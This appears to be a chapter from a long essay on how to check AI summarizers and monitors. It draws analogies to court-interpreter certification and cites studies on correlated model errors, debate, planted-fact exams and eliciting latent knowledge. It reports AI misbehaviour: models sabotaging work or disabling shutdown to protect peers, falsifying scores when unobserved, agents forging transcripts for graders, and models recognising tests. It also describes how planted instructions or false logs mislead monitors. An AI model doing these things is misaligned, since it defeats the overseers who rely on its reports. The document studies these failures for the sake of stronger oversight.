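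Some procedures save effort by rechecking only what the first model flags. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 compared AI-written papers with the originals and sorted each claim as supported, neutral or contradictory. A second AI system, with access to the original paper's code and data tables, then re-examined only the contradictory ones. This removes false alarms but cannot catch errors that the first model missed.

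A second model can also help without writing its own summary. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model reads the first model's answer, and a program measures how unlikely the words are under the second model's predictions. A high score suggests an error, and the system can pass the question to a stronger model. The method is meant for cases in which the first model is confident but wrong, so its own confidence doesn't reveal the error.

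### Estimating what both have missed

Suppose each summarizer misses 10% of the material items in a source. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they tend to overlook the same things, the figure is higher. Let p be the miss rate of each model and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the models always miss the same items. The share that both miss is

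p² + ρp(1 − p).

This follows from the definition of correlation. If we score a miss as 1 and a find as 0, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus p², and the variance of each is p(1 − p). Correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

With ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second summarizer still catches nearly half of what the first one missed, but it leaves more than five times as many gaps as an independent one would.

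The overlap between the two models' lists gives an estimate of how many items both missed, which nobody can count without going back to the source. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies this method to people searching for scientific papers and traces it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord.

Say model A lists 30 material items and model B lists 24, with 18 in common. B found 18 of A's 30 items, or 60%. If B is just as good at finding everything else, its 24 items are 60% of the total, so the total is 40. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap, here 30 × 24/18. The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different items, so both models missed about 4.

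The answer is rough because the numbers are so small. Webster and Kemp worked out the exact average and spread for searchers who each stop after a set number of items. Their formulas give an average of 5.7 missing items for this example, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

Suppose the lists have 22 items in common. The estimated total falls to 30 × 24/22, or 32.7, and the lists contain 32 different items, so almost nothing seems to be missing. But the true total could still be 40 if both models missed the same eight items. When readers tend to miss the same things, their lists overlap more and the summaries look more complete than they are.

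Researchers in other fields have had the same problem. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts how Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web in 1998 from the overlap between search engines. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others put the figure about 2.5 times higher. A review of French health records, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends using at least three sources, because researchers cannot tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. But a third model would be a poor third source if it tended to miss the same things as the first two.

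Summaries also break the method's assumption that every item is equally likely to appear. A good summarizer picks out the important items, so two good summarizers will make overlapping choices even if neither copies the other. The method works better when both models are asked to list everything relevant to a particular question, such as whether the agent exceeded its permissions.

The estimate can be badly wrong even for models from different developers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, so the true total was known to be 150. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, reviewed it in a fresh session and found 56 of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 102 errors, with 17 missed by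 both models, but they had actually both missed 65.

The correlation between their misses is only about 0.31, so even a modest correlation can ruin the estimate. Song's exact counts are less certain because a program matched the models' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, nobody checked the matches by hand, and Claude found only 37 and 29 errors in two further runs.

### How often models make the same mistakes

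In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

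A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for developer and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar result with 130 models. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracy, so it doesn't rise just because both are usually right. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and similarity still rose with accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly,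 so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the rise.

Both studies used models that are now old. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested somewhat newer ones on a task closer to checking a summary. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of short texts and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's label as correct.

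The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To express what this costs, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For nine judges this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more of the same kind could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Panels of people, simulated from the same labels, were worth roughly twice as much as the models.

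When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Some of the pairs were ambiguous, so the label most people chose may not have been the only reasonable one. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

The problem persists in more recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models decide which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. This agrees with the formula for joint misses. Two models that each err on 8% of items would both err on 0.6% of items if their errors were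 independent, but on 4.8% if the correlation were 0.56.

These experiments measured wrong verdicts, not facts left out of a summary, so the correlations may differ for omissions. I don't expect them to be zero, because Song's reviewers also missed many of the same problems in a text, and finding problems is much like deciding what to report.

### Whether variety helps

An auditor might try to avoid shared errors by choosing models from different companies or by changing the prompt. The table shows how much some of these changes helped.

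| What differed between the judges | Result |
|---|---|
| Developer (Kohli) | Error correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer |
| Developer, leading models only (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models |
| Random seed used in training (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.36 to 0.39 between two otherwise identical judges |
| Leading model and small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 |

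Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, but the nine judges were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered this to 1.9.

Only pairing a leading model with a much weaker one clearly reduced the overlap. Adding five small open-weight models, which made different mistakes, to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the small models also made more mistakes, and a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

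Whether that is a good trade depends on how disagreements are settled. In a vote, weak models can outvote a better one. If a person with the source settles each dispute, a weak model that notices one thing the others missed may be worth several false alarms. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of the correct answers that the vote missed were probably lucky guesses, but a person who looked into the disagreements could have recovered many of the rest.

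Song's results offer some support for using a different model. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the outside reviewers to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool did not exist. A summarizer with the same gap might mistake an accurate statement in the source for an error and change it in the summary.

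### A jury that had the correct answers

The jury that Li and colleagues tested, mentioned earlier, lacked variety, since its members, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1, were all from OpenAI. They assessed analyses in which three open-weight reasoning models looked for security flaws in code. Each juror saw the code, the model's reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer. The jurors voted on whether a flaw existed, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. Fixed rules then turned their votes into a verdict of correct, partially correct or incorrect.

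Human experts had judged 34 of the analyses incorrect. The jury labelled only 4 of them incorrect, 27 partially correct and 3 correct. One analysis claimed that a string containing hidden null characters would overflow a block of memory. The jurors all accepted it, but the overflow could not happen because the functions involved stop reading at the first null character.

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The jury's kappa with the human labels was between 0.16 and 0.29, depending on which model had written the analyses. A second human expert, who had the same material as the jury, reached 0.56 with the first expert on one model's analyses. The task was therefore hard for people too, but they did much better than the jury.

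Such a jury would fail less often in ordinary use than these figures suggest, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose a set with many monitoring errors. In most of its mistakes, the jury answered "partially correct", which might still have prompted a reader to look more closely. When stricter instructions required quoted evidence from the code for each condition that a flaw depended on, the jury overcorrected and labelled almost nothing correct.

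Li and colleagues also tried a jury with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When judging only whether an analysis was fully correct, this jury was right on 71% of one model's analyses and 81% of another's, compared with 66% and 74% for the OpenAI jury. This is weak evidence that mixing developers helps, because the gain was only three or four correct decisions in each set, and Google's model failed to return a usable vote in most cases, often leaving a jury of two.

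### Do models favour other models?

A second model might repeat the first model's errors by accident, but it might also be partial to the text it is checking. Song and others cite evidence that models prefer their own writing to other models'. Goel and colleagues tested whether this preference extends to models that resemble the judge. They had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

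In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of the answers from a larger Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

Good models resemble good judges, so the higher marks that judges give to similar models partly reflect quality. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the link between similarity and marks weakened but remained significant for all nine judges, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

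The remaining bias may also come from shared errors rather than favoritism. A judge model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct, whichever model wrote it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the same company. The cause of the bias makes little difference to someone who relies on a summary. If the summarizer makes the same mistake as the model it is summarizing, it may present that mistake as an ordinary step.

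Stronger evidence of partiality comes from experiments in which models could protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues gave eight models tasks in which another model faced shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to protect it, for example by deliberately making errors in their work or disabling the shutdown. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models assigned to grade others pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, and falsified the scores when they thought nobody was.

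The lead researcher told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting other models. But the models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents the researchers supplied, so they may have been playing along with the scenario. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the behaviour in several models and then replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who might be fired. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. That suggests a general reluctance to get a colleague into trouble, and gives little support to the idea that AI systems take each other's side.

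Reluctance to report colleagues would still be a serious fault in a summarizer. The auditor can reduce the temptation by not telling the summarizer who wrote the source or what will happen if the report is bad. In work by METR and Redwood Research, the model reading the agents' transcripts kept adopting the agents' point of view. Withholding those details might not have prevented this, because the transcripts themselves contained that point of view.

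### When the source misleads every reader

Some text can mislead any model that reads it. An agent's log might contain a false statement that a human has approved the work, or a copied web page with instructions addressed to AI systems. Two summarizers from different companies could both repeat the statement or follow the instructions, and the reader could then conclude from their agreement only that they had read the same text.

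The experiment by Yeadon and colleagues suggests how strong this effect can be. As described earlier, models overlooked errors in the reasoning when they were falsely assured that a wrong answer was correct. The researchers also tried the reverse, giving models 50 sound physics solutions and telling them that a different, wrong answer was correct. The models flagged more of the solutions, an increase of 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they claimed to have found a nonexistent error in an intermediate step. All seven models moved in the same direction in both experiments. The false answers were in the instructions, and a model may trust a statement in the source less, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement among seven models as seven independent judgments.

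Measuring correlations beforehand may not reveal the danger. Hossain and colleagues built a test set that concentrated the errors on items that misled judges biased towards one position in the list of responses. As the share of these items rose to 20%, the majority's decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Someone who looked only at the correlation would have thought the panel was becoming more independent.

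The best protection is to have a person check some of the source even where the summaries agree. Suppose a source contains 100 material items and two summarizers together report 95 of them. A person who reads a random tenth of the source should come across about ten of the items, and has roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one that both models missed. This is a weak check on one summary, but an auditor who repeats it over many summaries will learn how often both models miss the same item. It works only if the person can follow the source, and it will not reveal that a log was false to begin with.

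### Letting two models argue

Two summarizers that work separately have little reason to look for each other's mistakes. In a debate, one model defends a summary, another attacks it, and a judge decides which is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model and doesn't have to read the whole source. The debaters quote passages from the source, and a program checks that the quotations appear in it.

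Suppose the summary of the database move says that the agent copied all the records. The attacker quotes a line from the log, "12 records failed, leaving them out for now." This is strong evidence of an omission, and the judge did not have to search for it. The defender can reply with a later passage, such as "Retried the 12 failed records, all copied," but will struggle if there isn't one. Quotations alone can mislead, as we saw earlier, but here an opponent has a reason to supply the missing context.

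Debate rewards the second model for finding faults in the summary, giving it the same incentive as a party's interpreter in court. It works best for finding omissions, because a single passage from the source can prove that the summary left something out. If the second model reports no faults, however, that is reassuring only if it searched well.

The best-known test, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), used almost exactly this arrangement. Judges answered questions about stories they could not read. Two models that had the story argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Making the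 debaters more persuasive helped the judges, presumably because it is easier to argue well for an answer that the text supports.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a passage that the judge lacked. The results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see the whole question. In both studies, debate looks more useful for showing the judge what a text contains than for helping the judge work out whether an argument is valid.

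A summary dispute is usually of the first kind, but the experiments made it easier than it would be in practice because one debater always had the right answer to defend. When two models argue over a summary, nobody has told either of them about the deleted database. If both overlook it, they may argue about the 12 records instead and leave the judge more confident than before.

In 2026, Yeadon and colleagues used a debate to help label errors in 237 physics solutions written by AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 marked the first false step in each solution, GPT-5.5 challenged the verdict, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also made a separate assessment, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. Physicists independently labelled 174 of the solutions.

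The debate's verdicts matched the physicists' in 96% of cases on whether the final answer was right, and in 79% on whether the reasoning contained an error. When both identified an error, they chose the same step 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. Pairs of physicists also often disagreed, choosing the same step 43% of the time in a small pilot.

The models did respectably, but the result doesn't show that the debate helped. The researchers did not report how well Claude's first verdicts matched the physicists' labels, so the debate may have improved the verdicts, made them worse or changed them very little. Claude also judged a dispute it had taken part in, so its judgment may have been biased.

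People were needed most for solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Of the 237 solutions, 24 were of this kind, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of them, compared with only 26 of the other 213. A summary of such a solution would probably look fine because its conclusion is correct, and two models could easily agree that the summary was fine.

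## Testing and certifying the interpreter

Certification tests an intermediary before anyone relies on it. If the test is good, a court can accept a certified interpreter's later translations with some confidence, without paying a second interpreter to check each one.

*Court Interpretation* (Hewitt, 1995), a guide for American state courts, gives examples of what happened without such tests. A jail inmate who spoke Spanish interpreted for the courts and the jail more than 20 times in six months. On one occasion the inmate interpreted for a Laotian robbery suspect, whose language the inmate had begun to pick up from a fellow prisoner a month earlier. Elsewhere, a court gave a Spanish interpreter to a defendant who spoke Mixtec, an indigenous language of Mexico. The defendant served years in prison before the authorities commuted the sentence.

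### The federal examination

The US federal courts have certified interpreters since 1980. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2024) describes two stages. Candidates first take a multiple-choice test and need 75% in both English and Spanish. Those who pass can take an oral exam of about 45 minutes, which has a pass mark of 80%.

| Part of the oral exam | Material | Share of the mark |
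|---|---|---|
| Reading an English document aloud in Spanish | About 230 words, typically from a police report or similar document | 10% |
| Reading a Spanish document aloud in English | About 230 words of formal Spanish | 10% |
| Interpreting a lawyer's speech into Spanish while it plays | About 840 words at 120 words a minute | 30% |
| Interpreting questions and answers in both directions, during pauses | About 900 words, in passages of up to 50 | 35% |
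| Interpreting an English-speaking witness's testimony into Spanish while it plays | About 600 words at up to 160 words a minute | 15% |

The examiners choose in advance certain words and phrases, called scoring units, and mark the interpreter's rendering of each one right or wrong. Vocabulary, idioms and legal terms make up 45% of the units, and grammar and misleading similarities between the languages make up 27%. The other 28% test whether the interpreter keeps details that are easy to lose, such as numbers, swear words, "very", and phrases in the middle of a long sentence.

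Test writers adapt the texts from real court transcripts and documents. They list acceptable and unacceptable renderings of the units and add to the list after trying out the exam. Three certified interpreters score each part from a recording, and a lead rater checks their scores. Candidates swear to keep the contents secret, and the test centre destroys their notes.

According to Hewitt, the federal exam had 220 scoring units in the 1990s. If each had counted equally, a candidate could have mishandled 44 of them and still reached 80%. The units are not a random sample of speech, so error rates on the exam can't be applied directly to ordinary testimony. Raters score chosen words in the original, so an interpreter who invents a remark between two of them might lose no points.

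### Languages without an examination

The Administrative Office had certified just over 1,360 people by early 2024, an average of about 31 a year. According to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination*, the next date for both stages is 2027, and candidates need to find their own training because the federal courts offer none.

The exam covers only Spanish. The courts also once certified interpreters of Navajo and Haitian Creole, but U.S. Courts' *Interpreter Categories* lists those programs as discontinued. Interpreters of other languages can count as "professionally qualified" if they have passed certain tests run by the State Department, the United Nations or the National Center for State Courts. They can also qualify by belonging to some professional associations, as the New York State-Federal Judicial Council notes. Anyone else has to satisfy the court that they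 can interpret to and from English, and the courts pay them less.

A judge who assesses such an interpreter usually doesn't know the language. Courts also struggle to find a second interpreter for these languages, so both checks tend to be weak in the same cases.

### Pass rates and second chances

California runs its own court interpreter exam in 12 languages. The Court Interpreters Advisory Panel's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2026) come with a draft report on the results. From 2023 to 2025, 102 of the 1,197 people who took the oral exam passed, or 8.5%. In the first part of 2026, 9 of 201 passed. Interpreting while the speaker is still talking was the hardest part of the exam.

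A low pass rate shows that an exam is strict. Researchers would have to compare exam scores with recordings of later work to know whether the people who pass make few mistakes in court.

California is short of interpreters, and about a third of those it has are at least 65. Candidates must score 70 in every section of the exam in the same sitting. The draft report recommends letting them keep a pass in one section for up to two years while they retake the others. Sixty-one people have already passed every section in different sittings and could qualify immediately if they agreed to work for the courts. One panel member worried that the change would lower the standard, but others thought it reasonable.

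Letting candidates carry over passed sections would make it easier to pass by luck. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of passing each of three sections on any attempt, and the results are independent. The chance of passing all three together is 12.5% on one attempt and 41% over four attempts. If passes carry over, the chance of passing all three within four attempts is 82%, although the candidate is no better at interpreting. Real candidates improve between attempts, so the policy also helps people who deserve to pass.

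A stricter exam doesn't necessarily give courts better interpreters, because California judges can appoint someone who hasn't passed when no certified interpreter is available (Judicial Council of California, 2026). The council suggests reviewing the pass marks with the shortage of interpreters in mind. This is defensible if the alternative is someone who has passed no exam, but it means a certificate partly reflects how many interpreters the courts need.

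### Whether training reduces harmful errors

The best evidence on training comes from hospitals. In a study published in 2012, researchers recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking patients and families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They found 1,884 interpreting errors and judged that 18% could have affected the patient's care.

With professional interpreters, 12% of the errors were potentially harmful. With untrained interpreters, such as relatives or staff who happened to be available, the share was 22%, no better than the 20% with no interpreter at all.

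Among the professionals, those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less. Only 2% of their errors were potentially harmful, compared with 12% for the less trained group. Years of experience made no significant difference. This is a reason to doubt interpreters who cite their experience when they testify that their work is accurate.

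The study was observational, so people who completed 100 hours of training may already have been more careful or more fluent. Only 20 of the visits involved professionals. Hospital interpreters also did better in an earlier study with the same lead researcher, but the researchers classed 53% of their errors as potentially harmful, compared with 77% of other people's. The proportions evidently depend on the setting and on what researchers count as harmful, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

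California's figures fit the same pattern. From 2023 to 2025, 42 of the 125 candidates who took extra training after narrowly failing went on to pass (34%). They had nearly passed already, so the training can't account for all of their success. None of the 26 who retook the exam in spring 2026 passed, though 17 came within three points of passing.

These results support requiring training. They are weaker evidence for certification itself, because the hospital researchers compared hours of training, not exam results.

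### What developers have published about summarizers

AI developers describe their tests of a new model in a report called a system card. OpenAI's card for o1 (2024) included a test of the model that summarizes o1's reasoning. In 0.06% of responses, the summary contained disallowed content but o1's answer did not. In OpenAI's 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, the summarizer scored 0.95 on "not_unsafe", the share of outputs that an automated grader found to comply with the company's content policy.

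Both figures measure the safety of the content. The sentence "The agent ran all the tests" is safe, so it would pass either evaluation even if the agent had run none. The o1 evaluation also compared the summary with the answer, whereas an evaluation of faithfulness has to compare the summary with the raw reasoning.

Safety and faithfulness can conflict. If a model's reasoning includes instructions for making a weapon, a summary that repeats them is faithful but unsafe. Developers have good reason to train a summarizer to leave out such content, but that training rewards omission, and a safety score doesn't measure whether the summarizer has started omitting other things too.

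In April 2026, OpenAI added tests of o3's raw reasoning to the card. The tests compared how well a monitor could detect certain behaviour from the reasoning, from the actions and answers, or from all of these together. None of these monitors read the summaries that customers receive. The disclosures about GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon described earlier also concern the raw reasoning, and Anthropic's assurance that its summaries keep "the key ideas" is not a test result. A useful published result would name the summarizer, describe the sources and give separate rates for omissions and additions.

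### An examination with planted facts

The federal exam can serve as a model for such a test. An examiner takes real reasoning and logs from the kind of work the summarizer will cover, plants a known fact in each, and decides beforehand which renderings of it are acceptable. The table gives invented examples.

| Planted in the reasoning | Acceptable in the summary | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| "The test server is down, so I never ran the tests." | "It did not run the tests." | "It checked its work." |
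| "Probably 40 files, but I haven't counted." | "It estimated that there were 40 files." | "It found 40 files." |
| "I'm not allowed in this folder, but it's quicker." | "It knowingly entered a forbidden folder." | "It looked in another folder." |
| "Plan A would delete the backups. Use plan B." | "It rejected a plan that would have deleted the backups." | "It planned to delete the backups." |

The examiner should vary where the fact appears, since a summarizer may handle the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle. The fact must also fit its surroundings, because a sentence pasted into a log may stand out and be easier to report than a genuine entry. It is better to make the event actually happen, for example by switching off the test server before the agent starts work, and then confirm from the log that the agent skipped the tests.

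Each source with a planted event needs a partner, a matching source in which the event did not happen. A summarizer that always wrote "the agent skipped the tests" would never miss that event when it was planted, but would fail on every partner. The partners also catch invented reports of the planted events, which the federal exam misses. To catch other inventions, someone still has to check the whole summary against the source.

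A general test of a model's ability is a poor substitute for this. Hewitt criticized written screening tests for interpreters because reading a language well and interpreting speech are different skills. Similarly, a model may do very well on mathematics problems and still drop the word "probably" from a summary.

When a provider hides its models' reasoning, outsiders can't run this test on its summarizer, because only the provider can choose what the summarizer reads. A customer could ask the main model to write a particular sentence in its reasoning, but it would probably not comply. OpenAI found that o3 rarely followed users' instructions about its reasoning, and its success rate approached 1% when the reasoning was long. A customer can still switch off a test server and check whether the summary mentions the outage. If it doesn't, the customer can't tell whether the summarizer left the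 outage out or the model never wrote it down.

### What a clean result means

Suppose a summarizer reports all 300 planted facts in 300 separate sources. Let p be its true miss rate on sources like these. If the items are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, we set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

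The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. This means a summarizer with a miss rate of 1% or more would get a clean result at most about 5% of the time.

For n items with no misses, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 items with no misses. One miss in 300 items raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

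A miss rate of 1% may still be too high for a summarizer with millions of users. If each of a million summaries had one fact that it should report, the summarizer would leave out 10,000 of those facts.

The items must also be independent. An examiner might save work by planting ten facts in each of 30 sources, but a summarizer that loses track of one source may miss several of its facts together. If the correlation between misses in the same source is 0.3, the 300 items are equivalent to about 300/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 81, independent items, according to the survey formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges. The limit is then nearly 4%. Rewording the same fact 300 times causes a similar problem.

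A 1% limit on the overall error rate does not apply to each kind of fact. If only 50 of the 300 items concern forbidden actions, a perfect score on those 50 gives a limit of about 6% for that kind. For the same reason, the federal handbook warns candidates that their scores on separate parts of the test are based on too few items to show particular strengths and weaknesses.

Repeated attempts can make the result meaningless. A summarizer with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean result. A developer that tries 20 equally good versions, each on new items, has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean result, and could publish only that one. A certificate should list every attempt, and the examiner should retest the chosen version on new items.

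### Examining models that read other models

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is an exam much like this for monitors. It has 1,505 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair concern the same task but only one contains misbehaviour.

The pairs fall into three groups. The first covers open violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. The second covers answers swayed by a cue in the prompt. For these, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and incorrectly with it, so they could attribute the error to the cue. The third covers specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the test or the letter of its instructions without doing the intended task. Two experts had to agree on each example.

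Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors and measured each one's miss rate, the share of misbehaviour it passes as harmless, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless work it flags. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less generally raised more false alarms (correlation −0.54). A single accuracy score would hide this trade-off.

The researchers also told monitors to quote evidence whenever they reported misbehaviour. For open violations, this reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because the monitors flagged any suspicious words they could quote. It made little difference for swayed answers, where the influence may be spread over the whole text. Examiners should therefore test a monitor or summarizer with the instructions it will have in ordinary use.

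The most useful result for certification came from training a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. Before training, it missed 59% of the violations in code. After training on examples of such violations, it missed none and falsely flagged only 3% of harmless code, but it missed 86% of the specification gaming in code. A version trained on the full collection of 153,581 examples still missed 70% of the specification gaming, compared with 49% for the untrained model.

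An examiner who tested the first trained version only on open violations would have wrongly certified it as an excellent monitor. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had the same problem. Larger models may transfer what they learn better, but the researchers trained only small models and mostly tested cheaper ones.

A monitor's rates on balanced pairs are also a poor guide to how often its warnings are right in practice. If one response in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, a monitor that misses 10% of those responses and flags 5% of harmless ones will correctly flag 90 of every 100,000 responses and wrongly flag nearly 5,000. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right, compared with about 95% in the exam, where half the responses contain misbehaviour.

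### When a certificate stops applying

A court interpreter's certificate belongs to one person, whose skills change slowly, yet courts still receive complaints about certified interpreters. A summarizer's provider can replace the model, shorten the summaries or rewrite the instructions overnight under the same product name, without the reader noticing. A summarizer's certificate should therefore identify the exact version, instructions and settings. Each summary should list them too, and any change to them should require a new test.

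The sources can also change while the summarizer stays the same. A summarizer that passed a test on one model's reasoning may fail on that of a newer model that writes less down or uses words in unfamiliar ways. The examiner then has to collect new sources, because the 1% limit applies only to sources like those in the test. The Judicial Council of California similarly suggests reviewing its exams to keep up with current court vocabulary.

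Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing models than when testing people, who leave the test centre without notes. When an outsider sends questions to a model, its provider receives every one and may store it. If the questions later enter the training data, the next version may have learned the answers.

A more serious problem is that models may recognize the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may well be better at recognizing tests.

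Recognizing a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way afterwards. Human interpreters always know when they are taking the federal exam. The exam tests their ability, and courts rely on the oath and the threat of punishment to make them use it at work. A summarizer's exam has to provide evidence of both ability and conduct. Some evidence suggests that a model's conduct can fall short of its ability. Some of the models that Potter and colleagues tested falsified another model's scores when they thought nobody was watching. The agents that attacked Hugging Face forged parts of their transcripts because they expected a grader to read them.

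An examiner can make tests harder to recognize by using real tasks and by mixing planted items into ordinary work long after certification. Checking the summarizer's reasoning for signs that it recognized a test also helps, though a model may recognize one without writing that down. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders may then give a hint, with the uncertainties described earlier. If the miss rate is higher on items that seem least like a test, the examiner should rely on that rate.

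### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the most fundamental objection in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The objection applies even to a new test that nobody could recognize.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault as its main example. The system controls the vault's machinery and predicts what a camera will show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted video and choose actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system may have to represent the theft internally, even though the video still appears to show the diamond in place.

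People therefore want to train a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on situations in which they know the answer. This training could produce what the report calls a direct translator, which answers according to what the system represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

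| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If people train and test the reporter only on the first two situations, both versions score perfectly. Adding more situations of the same kind won't help, because both versions give the same answer whenever people can work out the truth. Including the third situation could make matters worse, because people who believed the picture would mark "yes" as correct, rewarding the human simulator and penalizing the direct translator.

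The objection is strongest when the source is a model's activations, which nobody can read. It is weaker for a summary of plain English reasoning, because an examiner with enough time can read the whole source and find out whether it mentions the tests. That leaves few facts that only the summarizer could know. The objection becomes stronger again when people can't follow the reasoning or when the log is false. A model reading the forged transcripts in the Hugging Face case might notice the forgery and still report that the command ran, because a human reader would have thought so.

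### Proposed remedies and later results

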